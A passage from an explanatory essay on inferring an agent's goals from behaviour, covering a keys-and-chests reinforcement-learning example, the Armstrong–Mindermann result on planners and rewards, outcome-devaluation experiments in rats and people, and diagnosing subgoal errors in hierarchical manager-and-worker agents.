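| Yellow gem | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Blue gem | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Holding keys | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

If the agent unlocks the door, adding the new candidate makes little difference. The blue gem's probability falls only from 90% to 86%, because an agent that wanted to hold keys would not have given one up, except perhaps to reach more keys behind the door. So the wasted key in the original example is good evidence against a key goal. Keys and chests offers weaker evidence of this kind, because stepping onto a chest uses up a key automatically.

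If the agent fetches the other two keys, an observer using the old list keeps the same probabilities as after the first key, with 43% each for the blue and yellow gems and 14% for the red. The observer can only conclude that the agent wants some gem and is pursuing it in an odd way. With the new list, the observer gives a 97% probability to the goal of holding keys.

That 97% depends on how the observer thinks gem seekers plan. Suppose one gem seeker in ten habitually gathers every key first, and so takes each of the two steps with probability 0.9. The probability of the key goal then falls to 75%, even though the agent has done exactly the same thing. If half of all gem seekers have the habit, it falls to 40%.

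A method that allows goals at every level can also favour the means over the end. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) allow any task in a hierarchy to be a candidate goal, so "get a key" could compete with "get the blue gem". When two plans explain the observed actions equally well, their method favours the shorter one, because a longer plan spreads its probability over more possible stopping points. Suppose an observer has watched 8 steps that end at a key, and the full plan for the gem takes 20. If the agent is equally likely to have completed any number of steps, from none to all, the probability of having seen exactly 8 is 1/9 for the key plan and 1/21 for the gem plan. This alone favours the key by 2.3 to 1. A means always takes fewer steps than the plan it belongs to, so this calculation favours the means until the agent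 does something further.

### Why behaviour can't settle it

In the example, the verdict depended on an assumption about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing more behaviour can't replace such assumptions.

They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

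p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π, which is what the agent would do in every situation, and has to work out the planner p and the reward function R. Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The key collector could therefore want chests, want keys or want to avoid both, as long as its planner gathers the keys first whatever the goal.

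Such a planner seems contrived, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy. Applied to the key collector, they are:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces its actual behaviour.
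- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each move it actually makes and 0 for any other move, and its planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward. It is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does.
- The agent gets −1 for each move it makes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the lowest immediate reward. It hates every step and is perfectly bad at getting what it wants.

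These pairs are simple because they need at most a few more instructions than the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. Adding the instruction "run p on R" to the shortest program for that pair produces π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the absurd pairs. If the extra instructions take 50 bits and the shortest program takes 1,000, no absurd pair needs more than 1,050 bits.

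A similar trick reverses the goal. If we replace R with −R, and p with a planner that flips the sign of any reward function and then plans as p would, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. Describing an agent as wanting chests open and planning fairly well is therefore about as simple as describing it as wanting them shut but flipping the sign of its reward before planning.

The severity of this problem depends on how simple the sensible explanation is. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so if the absurd pairs were 50 bits longer than the sensible one, they would have almost no weight. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is the longer one, but their reasons concern people, whose biases would take a great many exact numbers to describe. "Wants chests, gathers keys first" is much shorter, but it describes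 an idealized agent. An explanation of the trained network would also have to cover habits such as chasing its inventory icons. Even for the idealized agent, "likes both chests and keys, and plans well" is about as short and could fit the same behaviour, so simplicity gives little help in deciding whether the agent values keys for themselves or only as a means to chests.

An observer can also explain an agent's behaviour by varying the beliefs attributed to it, as well as the goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat a system as a perfect planner for some combination of goal and beliefs, and show that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. The key collector could be planning perfectly to open the last chest if it believes the chest opens only for an agent that has collected every key.

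### What an observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make such an assumption explicit by specifying a short search that ignores doors, and this assumption excludes all three absurd planners.

A wrong assumption about how an agent plans can be worse than none, because the observer may become confident in the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far an agent can depart from each standard planner model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarize an earlier result showing that the assumption of noisy rationality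 reliably leads to the right optimal behaviour only if the real agent takes the best action more often than any other. An agent that always gathers surplus keys first violates this condition on every map where doing so wastes time.

Watching the agent under more conditions helps only once the observer has ruled out some planners. The test with mud around the surplus keys, for example, can separate a key goal from a chest goal only if the agent considers action costs at all. If the agent is known to be optimal, seeing what it does under every possible set of environmental rules determines its reward function, apart from harmless rescaling. But even this much observation isn't enough when the planner is unknown, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do everywhere.

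Schwarzer and colleagues propose learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples in which the reward is known. This needs no explicit model of the planner, and they prove that with enough data it gives the best possible inferences, provided the new behaviour comes from the same kind of agent as the examples. To apply it to keys and chests, a researcher could train some agents to collect keys and others, with deliberately weakened planning, to open chests, using maps with every ratio of keys to chests. A program could then learn to tell the two groups apart. But the original key collector trained on a narrow range of maps, which may make it a different kind of agent from both groups. Adding narrowly trained agents to the examples, labelled with their training reward, wouldn't solve this, because the researcher is trying to find out whether such agents adopted that reward as their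 goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how the agent reaches its decision. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she is winning, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the rewards are opposite. If Alice were a program, someone who knew what each variable stood for could read the code to see whether the decision used the cards or Bob's manner. A trained network has no labelled variables, so researchers who look inside one for a goal must first establish what its internal signals represent.

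## Rats that keep pressing after the food loses its value

Psychologists use a standard test, called outcome devaluation, to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. A hungry rat may press a lever that delivers food because it wants the food, or because practice has made pressing automatic. Both kinds of pressing look the same as long as the food is good, so researchers make the food unattractive and see whether the rat still presses.

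### The devaluation test

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. The researchers then made the rats averse to one of the foods by injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, after they had eaten it. For one group, this was the food they had pressed for, and for a control group, it was the other food. Finally, the rats went back to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

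This test has to withhold the food because, if pressing still delivered it, a rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty. It would then stop even if it had never pressed to get the food. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Both groups had been ill, and a later check showed that their aversions were about equally strong, so the rats were apparently pressing to get that particular food.

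Adams went on to study longer training in 1982. Some rats earned 100 rewards by pressing and others earned 500, and then the food lost its value for some of the rats in each group. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in those that had earned 500.

Psychologists call a rat's pressing goal-directed if it declines when the food loses its value, and a habit if it continues regardless. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what it leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the time. A habit is a response that a situation triggers whatever the outcome is currently worth.

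Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat loses its sensitivity to the food's value because, late in training, it no longer experiences any link between changes in how it presses and changes in how much food it gets. Short training can have the same effect if pressing faster earns hardly any more food, so the amount of training may not be what matters. The key collector had a similar gap in its experience, because it rarely held a useless key in training.

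### Two systems in parallel

A common explanation is that two systems compete to control behaviour. The model-based system predicts what each action will lead to and works out how good that outcome is now. The model-free system stores a value for each action in each situation and changes that value only when the action turns out better or worse than expected. At every step, some arbitration process sets how much influence each system has.

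This explains Adams's result well. Getting ill after eating doesn't change the stored value of pressing the lever, and a test without food gives the rat little chance to correct that value. A rat whose pressing is under model-free control should therefore keep pressing.

Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, object that overtrained rats also fail a test in which they do get feedback. They trained 32 rats to press for sugar solution, half for 120 rewards and half for 360. When the rats had drunk their fill of sugar, only the 120-reward group pressed less. After some retraining, the researchers reversed the rule for some of the rats. Sugar now arrived every 10 seconds without a press, and each press delayed it by 10 seconds. The rats with less training learned to press less, but the overtrained rats pressed as much as control rats whose presses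 had no effect.

A model-free system should learn from those delays, but its defenders can reply that stored values become slow to change after long training. They can't explain the devaluation test by slow learning, since there is no food to learn from, but they can explain it by the stored values themselves. Dezfouli and Balleine's main advantage is that they explain both results with one mechanism.

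### A sequence that runs unchecked

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that the rat is still planning, but with larger units. Actions it often performs together merge into a sequence, and the rat chooses the whole sequence and carries it out without checking the result of each step. The paper's example is someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. Choosing the restaurant is goal-directed, but walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out can follow automatically.

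Sequences save time, at the risk of taking a wrong step. In the 2012 model, an agent joins action a′ to the action before it if

R̄·τ > Σ P(s′)·[V(s′) − Q(s′, a′)]

where R̄ is the average reward per second and τ (tau) is the number of seconds saved by not stopping to decide. The right side is the expected loss from always taking a′ next. It adds up, over each situation s′ that might follow, the probability P(s′) times the gap between the value of the best action there, V(s′), and the value of a′.

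In one of their simulations, a planned action takes 0.4 seconds and an automatic one takes 0.1, so τ is 0.3 seconds. If the animal earns 0.2 rewards per second, joining the actions gains 0.06 of a reward. Suppose each mistake loses a whole reward. If a′ is wrong one time in 20, the expected loss is 0.05, which is less than the gain, so the sequence forms. If a′ is wrong one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.1 and the animal does better to keep deciding.

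A rat in a lever experiment presses the lever, goes to the food tray, eats and presses again. After enough repetitions, "go to the tray, then press" becomes a single unit, with the food in the middle. The rat then evaluates only the sequence as a whole, so its planning doesn't take into account that the food has lost its value. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, call this a planning mistake. The pressing is therefore a habit at the level of single actions but goal-directed at the level of the sequence.

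The reverse is also possible. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* points out that an animal could select an action by habit even though the action is goal-directed. A key collector of this kind would set off for the next key out of habit but plan an efficient route to it.

### Evidence for sequences

If rats choose whole sequences for their outcomes, devaluing the food at the end of a sequence should immediately affect how often they perform it. Dezfouli and Balleine cite a 2009 experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, in which rats performed two actions in one order for one food and in the opposite order for another. When one of the foods lost its value, the rats performed the actions less often in the order that earned it.

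The model also predicts that habits will weaken during a test without food, because saving time becomes less valuable as the average reward R̄ falls, and the sequences break up. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this on 20 rats that had each earned about 450 rewards. For the first five minutes, rats pressed equally often whether or not the food had lost its value. In the last five minutes, those with an aversion to it pressed less. This fits the prediction, but the researchers acknowledge that the rats may instead have responded to the change in conditions when food stopped arriving.

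The 2013 experiment tested the account on 15 people, with 270 trials each. On each trial, a person pressed one of two buttons to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed one of the same two buttons to play it. Each button brought up its usual machine 70% of the time and the other machine otherwise. Suppose someone presses left, then right, and wins. On the next trial the person presses left again, but the other machine appears. The win on the first machine doesn't show which button wins on this one, so someone who decides afresh has no reason to press right again.

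People tended to press right anyway, and faster than when they switched. They didn't show this tendency after starting with the other button, so they weren't simply assuming that "right" was good on both machines. A comparison of models favoured sequences over parallel systems with about 99% confidence. Dezfouli and Balleine claim only that a model-free system isn't needed to explain these choices, not that they have ruled it out. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) still describes the two accounts as competing.

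### Pull the chain, then press the lever

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment that most closely matches fetching a key and then opening a chest. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in a fixed order to get a drink. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the others did the reverse. After a single session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats immediately received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar.

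In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had immediately become ill performed the last action less than the others, but they performed the first action just as often. This looks like an agent that has lost interest in chests but still collects keys. An observer could easily conclude that the first action had become a habit, or even a goal in itself.

A second experiment suggests otherwise. Sixteen new rats became ill straight after the sugar session, and half of them then tasted sugar again, with the lever and chain out of reach. In the test, the rats that had tasted sugar again performed the first action less than rats that had only tasted water. The first action had depended on the value of sugar, but the rats apparently had to taste the sugar again to learn that they no longer liked it. An animal can therefore keep pursuing a means because it hasn't yet fully learned that the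 end is worthless.

### Failures to find habits in people

Long training has produced habits much less reliably in people than in rats. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that people who had trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, but people who had trained for one day did not. Three later studies failed to replicate this. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), reports five failed attempts to induce habits.

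Some apparent habits may be failures to devalue the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, had 107 people press buttons for pictures of gold and diamonds, which were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told participants that one of the pictures would now lose them money. Both groups pressed much less for that picture. The share of people who adjusted strongly was higher after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55). Those who adjusted least tended to rate the devalued picture higher, and some seem to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier studies that used food. Someone who keeps pressing for a snack may still want it, perhaps to eat later.

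In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues tried a different test, in which responding prevents the reward, but it didn't detect habits either. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that even in animals, the effect of long training doesn't always replicate.

The theory is changing as well. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) models habits as action sequences, but finds that repetition strengthens them even without reward. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, acknowledge that inferring a habit from insensitivity to the outcome is controversial, because researchers lack a positive definition of habit. Similarly, if the key collector ignores the value of chests, that doesn't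 by itself show that it values keys.

### Devaluing the chests

An experimenter would run this test on the key collector by first putting it on maps that have chests but no loose keys, with some keys already in its inventory. Opening chests would bring no reward, or a small penalty, until the agent stopped opening them. The experimenter would then switch off learning, return the agent to maps full of keys and count how many it collected. As in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, a control agent should get the same amount of extra training, but with a different rewarded object losing its value. Otherwise, a drop in key collecting might be due only to the extra training.

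An agent whose terminal goal is keys should collect as many as before. One that wants chests, and plans using their current value, should stop collecting keys. One that values both should still collect keys but go less far out of its way for them. An agent that only responds to images of keys should keep collecting them, because the extra training gave it no reason to change that response.

A chest-seeking agent with a fixed plan is harder to predict. If its plan is "collect all the keys, then open the chests", the chests come at the end, like the food in the experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, so devaluing the chests should stop the whole sequence. But if the agent has learned "open a chest, then fetch the next key", the chest falls inside the sequence, like the food between the tray and the lever, and the agent would keep fetching keys. So if the agent stops collecting keys and the control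 agent doesn't, that is good evidence that it wanted the keys for the chests. If it continues, it may want keys, be responding to images or be running a sequence unchecked.

The original agent's policy is frozen and doesn't observe reward, so it can't learn that chests have lost their value. A penalty added only at test time fails for the same reason. A rat is still learning when it falls ill after a meal, but this agent would behave exactly as before under all four readings.

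Letting the network learn during the devaluation stage solves only part of the problem. Training adjusts the agent's actions in the situations it meets, and the maps in that stage contain no loose keys. The agent might therefore go on fetching keys even if it had learned to fetch them only because they led to chests, much as the rats kept performing the first action until they tasted the sugar again. Training on chests could also cause the opposite error by accidentally changing how the agent responds to keys, since the same weights process both.

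A better option is to train a new agent that can see whether chests give reward. For example, the maze could have a green border when they do and a red one when they don't. During training, the red border would appear only on maps without loose keys, and the ordinary game would always have a green border. The test would then combine loose keys with a red border for the first time. If the agent left the keys alone, it would probably have combined the two lessons, as the rats did in 1981, although the experimenter would need to check that red didn't just make it less active. If it kept collecting them, its goal might be the keys themselves, or it might be unable to combine what it had learned.

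## Agents with a separate manager and worker

Some artificial agents have a manager, which picks a subgoal such as a key, and a worker, which picks the actions that reach it. Researchers call this design hierarchical reinforcement learning. An experimenter can read each subgoal as the manager sets it, whereas with rats and the key collector, the experimenter has to infer from behaviour whether fetching something is a subgoal. The experimenter can also replace either the manager or the worker and see whether the behaviour changes.

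### Fetching a key in Montezuma's Revenge

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes such an agent, built to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, get past a skull and pick up a key, which earns 100 points. Taking the key to a door earns another 300. These points come so late that they give an agent almost nothing to learn from on their own. A standard agent of the time scored 0, and the best earlier system averaged about 4 points.

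In the new agent, a hand-built detector finds objects on the screen, such as ladders, doors and the key. The manager picks one of them. The worker sees the screen with that object marked and moves until it reaches the object or the episode ends. Another component checks whether the player has reached the object and, if so, rewards the worker. The manager then picks again.

The two parts learn from different rewards. The worker learns only from reaching the marked object and the manager only from the game's points. The manager's estimate of what subgoal g is worth in situation s is

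Q(s, g) = expected [points scored while the worker pursues g + γ · max Q(s′, g′)]

where s′ is the situation when the worker stops, and the maximum is over the subgoals g′ that the manager could pick next. A subgoal can therefore have a high value without earning any points itself, if it leads to a situation in which the next subgoal does.

For the first 2.3 million steps, the manager picked objects at random while the worker learned to reach them. Both parts then trained together for about 2 million more steps. The manager picked the key more and more often, and the agent eventually scored around 400 points per episode, about what it gets for collecting the key and opening one door.

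In a smaller experiment, the manager learned to choose subgoals that were useful only as a means. The agent starts at the second of six positions in a row, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. Its reward is 1 if it has visited the sixth position and 0.01 otherwise. Each attempt to move right fails half the time. Ordinary Q-learning went straight to the first position and earned 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could choose any position as a subgoal, learned to pick the fourth, fifth or sixth and earned about 0.13 on average.

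### Options and later designs

Options are a more general way to describe a worker's skills. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) defines an option by the situations in which it may start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it stops. A high-level policy chooses among options. For example, "fetch a key" could start wherever a key is within reach and stop when the agent picks it up. To prevent hoarding, a designer could add the missing condition that the option may start only while chests outnumber the keys in hand.

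Later designs differ mainly in what the manager gives the worker. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, an agent whose manager gives the worker a change in position to achieve and chooses a new one after a fixed number of steps. In *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the manager can pick any point on the map, and a route planner divides the route into waypoints. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models for the manager and the worker, and adds a third part that keeps a short summary of progress on the current subtask. Without the summary, the agent cannot tell many different situations apart.

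A manager's choices don't always explain what the agent does. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported success with a manager-and-worker agent on Montezuma's Revenge. In a later note, its authors wrote that an agent without a manager did just as well when trained on the same mix of rewards, and that the manager's decisions didn't seem to contribute much. An experimenter can test for this by having the manager pick subgoals at random. If the score stays the same, the manager's subgoals are a poor guide to what the agent is pursuing.

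### Four places for a subgoal error

If a manager-and-worker agent hoards keys in the keys-and-chests game, the fault could lie in the top-level reward, the manager's estimates, the test of whether a subgoal is reached, or the worker's skill.

The top-level reward may include points for keys. Collecting a key in Montezuma's Revenge earns 100 points, so an agent that fetched a useless extra key there would be pursuing exactly what its designers rewarded. In keys and chests, only chests earn reward, so the top-level reward would include keys only if the designers had made a mistake.

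If the reward is correct, the manager may still overestimate what a surplus key is worth, which would be a planning error.

A faulty test of whether the agent has reached its subgoal can produce stranger behaviour. If the object detector mistook the icons in the inventory display for keys, the manager could pick an icon, and the worker would push towards it until the episode ended. This would look just like the key collector chasing its own inventory. Kulkarni and colleagues say their agent still cannot interrupt a subgoal partway, so it could not give up on the icon. The test can also be too loose. Hwang and colleagues count a subgoal as reached when the agent comes within a set distance of it, and if that distance were too large, an agent could turn back just before touching a chest.

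Finally, the manager may pick a chest and the worker may fail to get there, picking up keys as it blunders around.

Even a single failure can be hard to attribute to the manager or the worker. In a test run that Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate, the manager picked the key as the subgoal, and the player ran into the skull and died. The worker failed to reach the key, but if it usually fails on that route, the manager should have picked an easier subgoal first. On the next attempt, the manager picked a ladder, then the key, then the door, and the worker reached all three. The agent's choices were also partly random during the test run (a setting of 0.1), so the collision may have been bad luck.

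### Replacing one part at a time

A more reliable way to find the fault is to replace one part at a time with a perfect one and see which replacement restores performance. This test would be fairly easy to run on keys and chests. A program that searches through every useful order of keys and chests could replace the manager, and a shortest-path program could replace the worker. The game's own record of what the agent holds could replace the test of whether it has reached a subgoal. The reward is harder to replace because the manager's estimates already reflect the reward it trained on, so the agent would have to be retrained with the new one.

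The table gives invented results for two agents on maps with three chests. Both agents have the right reward and a correct test of whether they have reached a subgoal. An agent opens a chest only if its manager picks useful subgoals and its worker reaches them. Agent A's manager has a 40% chance of picking useful subgoals, and its worker has a 90% chance of reaching them. For agent B, both chances are 50%.

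| Part replaced | Chests opened by A | Chests opened by B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| Top-level reward, with retraining | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| Manager's estimates | 2.70 | 1.50 |
| Test of whether a subgoal is reached | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| Worker | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Manager's estimates and worker | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Agent A's problem is clearly its manager. A perfect worker hardly helps, since it only reaches the wrong subgoals more reliably. Replacing only the manager or only the worker gets agent B no more than half the possible score, and an experimenter who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the main fault was somewhere else. It is therefore worth replacing parts in pairs as well.

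*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a simulated block-pushing task. A planner that searched directly over movements reached goals 50 steps away in 52.7% of attempts. Adding a manager that set intermediate subgoals lowered this to 38.7%. When the researchers replaced the manager's subgoals with situations from a recorded run that reached the goal, the same worker succeeded 73.3% of the time. Most of the failures therefore came from the manager, although more than a quarter of attempts still failed with good subgoals.

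They also traced the fault further inside the manager, which has a model that predicts where a stretch of movement will lead and a search for the stretches that end closest to the goal. Given movements from real recordings, the model predicted the first subgoal fairly well, with an error of 0.081. When the search chose the movements, the error rose to 0.347 at the first subgoal and fell to 0.011 at the second. The search had found plans that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a useless first subgoal, so this manager had the right goal and planned badly. Success rose to 64.0% when they kept the search close to movements from the training data and had the worker follow the resulting subgoals in order without changing them.

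*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studies robots with a manager that issues instructions in words and a worker that turns them into movements. When the researchers replaced the worker with a scripted one that carried out instructions almost perfectly, the full system succeeded about 95% of the time on a set of long tasks. But even with this worker, success could fall to nearly zero when they removed parts of the manager, such as its memory or its description of the scene.

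The same paper points out that a perfect worker would make the manager almost unnecessary, because it could carry out the whole task from a single instruction. For the test to be informative, the replacement worker should be perfect only at reaching the subgoal it receives. The replacement manager should likewise choose subgoals that suit the real worker, since the best subgoals for a perfect worker may be too hard for the real one.

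An experimenter should also control whether the manager can replan after a failure, because replanning can hide faults in either the manager or the worker. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026), a simulated robot succeeded 83.3% of the time without replanning and 89.8% with it. After three rounds in which the manager and worker adapted to each other, the rates rose to 92.1% and 95.2%.

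### How the worker's failures shape the manager

The substitution test shows which part is at fault now, but the other part may have caused the fault earlier in training. A manager learns the value of a subgoal from the results of the worker's attempts to reach it. If the worker was bad at reaching chests early in training, the manager may keep favouring keys after the worker has improved.

Suppose the manager has picked "chest" 600 times. The worker succeeded in 10% of the first 500 attempts and 90% of the last 100. If the manager learns equally from all of them, it estimates a success rate of (50 + 90)/600, or about 23%, although the true rate is now 90%. If it values fetching another key at 0.4 of a chest, it will pick the key. It will then rarely try chests, so its estimate will rise slowly. If training stops here, installing a perfect worker won't help, because the manager will still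 send it to fetch keys. The test would correctly locate the error in the manager's estimates, even though the worker's early failures caused it.

This is a case of what researchers call the off-policy problem: the manager is learning from experience that an older version of the worker produced. One could discard the old experience, but then training would need much more data. Nachum and colleagues keep it and change the labels. For each stored stretch of behaviour, HIRO looks for the subgoal that would have made the current worker act as the old one did. It scores a candidate subgoal g̃ by

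−½ · Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is the action that the old worker took in situation sᵢ, and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would take there if it were pursuing g̃. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. The one with the highest score replaces the original.

For example, suppose the manager asked for a move of five squares to the right, and the old worker managed only two. The current worker would move five. HIRO would probably relabel the episode as a request for two squares, because that request would make the current worker move as the old one did. The manager then no longer learns that asking for five squares moves the agent only two.

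Relabelling would remove some of the unfair evidence against chests, because an old failure to reach a chest becomes a successful trip to wherever the worker ended up. But the manager would still have to try chests again to find out that the worker can now reach them.

Nachum and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated four-legged robot. In one task, the robot must walk around a block and push it aside, because heading straight for the target jams the block in its path. In another, it must push a block into a chasm to make a bridge. The correction helped substantially on these two harder tasks, though agents without it often did quite well on the others. Training the worker first and then freezing it also avoids the problem. This approach did better than HIRO when the robot only had to gather apples and avoid bombs, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed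 to keep learning as it reached new places.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) instead trains each part as if the parts below it were already optimal. It also penalizes the manager for some of the subgoals that the worker misses, but only when the worker was acting without the random actions it uses to explore. This worked better than penalizing every miss or none, presumably because a miss during random exploration is weak evidence about whether the subgoal was reasonable. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two kinds of relabelling in a U-shaped maze. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's sped it up more.

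Hwang and colleagues deliberately let the worker's failures count against a subgoal. When the worker misses a subgoal, the episode ends and the manager records a return of zero for it. If the worker gets partway, the manager also receives credit for the last waypoint the worker reached. The tests included mazes in which a simulated ant must collect one or two keys before going to a final target. The agent learned to collect both keys and reach the target in three decisions. When the researchers replaced this rule with ordinary relabelling for the manager, the agent failed to learn the two-key maze at all.

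The rule is risky for keys and chests because a few early failures could make chests look worthless. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that it can make the agent too cautious, and add a separate exploration policy that keeps proposing places the agent has seldom visited. Their mazes can't show whether this would prevent hoarding, because the agent needs every key it is supposed to collect.

### The worker's goal is the manager's means

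Even after the substitution test has located an error, how to describe it depends on whether the description is of the worker, the manager or the whole agent. Suppose the manager picks a surplus key and the worker fetches it. The worker has made no mistake, because its goal was to get the key, and it earns the same reward whether or not there is a chest left to open. For the manager, the key was a poor means to a chest, and the agent as a whole has made a planning error.

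A faulty worker is no easier to classify. Imagine two agents whose managers correctly pick a chest. One worker wanders and never reaches it. The other, which trained mostly on key subgoals, ignores the instruction and goes efficiently from key to key. Substituting a perfect worker would restore performance in both agents, so the substitution test gives the same result, even though the first worker shows capability misgeneralization and the second shows goal misgeneralization. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to watch what the original worker does when the manager picks a chest, just as the experimenter had to watch the original key collector.

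Judging only by its behavior, the second agent's terminal goal would also seem to be keys, although its manager has chosen chests every time. An observer who could read only the manager's subgoals would conclude that the terminal goal is chests.

The manager's and worker's roles are often less separate than this. In *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the best results came from workers that were rewarded both for reaching the subgoal and for scoring points in the game. Such a worker partly pursues the end itself, so it might reasonably ignore a bad subgoal.

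The manager is also a trained network, and after training its choices depend only on its estimates. If it rates a surplus key highly, it may falsely expect the key to lead to a chest, or it may have come to value the key itself. The estimate Q(s, g) combines immediate and later reward in a single number, so it can't show which. A separate manager therefore makes the subgoals visible but doesn't automatically reveal the terminal goal.

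Some planners store the two quantities separately. Skipper, an agent from Mingde Zhao's thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, builds a small graph of possible targets. For each pair of targets, it estimates how much reward the agent will collect on the way from one to the other and how much the journey will discount any later reward. In keys and chests, an experimenter could check whether such a planner predicts reward at a surplus key or only later, at a chest. Predicting reward at the key would suggest that the planner values keys in themselves, while predicting it only at a chest would suggest that it wrongly predicts what keys lead to.

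### Planners that invent impossible targets

Zhao also ran a substitution test on Skipper in small mazes with lava, where a program could compute the best plan and the best movements exactly. One version of the agent received perfect plans and another had a perfect worker. The comparison indicated errors at both levels, as with the invented agent B. A major symptom of the planning errors was that the agent pursued targets it could never reach.

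In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) examine this fault in agents that use a generative model to propose their own targets. Their main test is a maze game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster. The episode ends if the agent reaches the monster without both items or steps into lava. The agent can't put down an item it has picked up.

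Some of the targets the model proposes don't exist in the game, such as a picture of the maze with no agent in it. Others are real situations that the agent can no longer reach. For instance, when the agent already holds both the sword and the shield, the model may propose a situation in which it has neither. For Skipper, about 3% of the proposed targets were of the first kind and 5% of the second.

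These rates are low, but a planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and impossible targets can inflate that estimate. In an invented example, an agent with both items has a safe 35-step route to the monster. The generative model proposes a target in which the agent stands on solid ground at a spot that is actually lava, which seems to allow a 12-step route. With γ = 0.99, the real route is worth 0.70 and the imaginary one 0.89, so the planner picks the imaginary one. Skipper plans over 12 targets at a time by default. If each had an independent 8% chance of being impossible, about 63% of its graphs would contain at least one impossible target.

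The remedy is an evaluator, a small additional network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a proposed target. After each step, the evaluator updates its estimate D by the rule

D(s, target) ← 1 + D(s′, target)

where s′ is the next situation. D is zero when the agent arrives and infinite if the episode ends without it arriving. If the agent can never reach the target, each update adds a step and no arrival ever brings the estimate back down, so it keeps rising. The planner can then reject the target, or treat any reward beyond it as infinitely delayed and therefore worthless.

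The evaluator needs examples of impossible targets to learn this. The usual training method takes targets from places that the agent later reached, so all of them are possible. Zhao and colleagues take half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes in the same maze, and a quarter from the generative model itself. For example, an agent that has already picked up the sword can't reach a target from an earlier episode in which it picked up the shield first.

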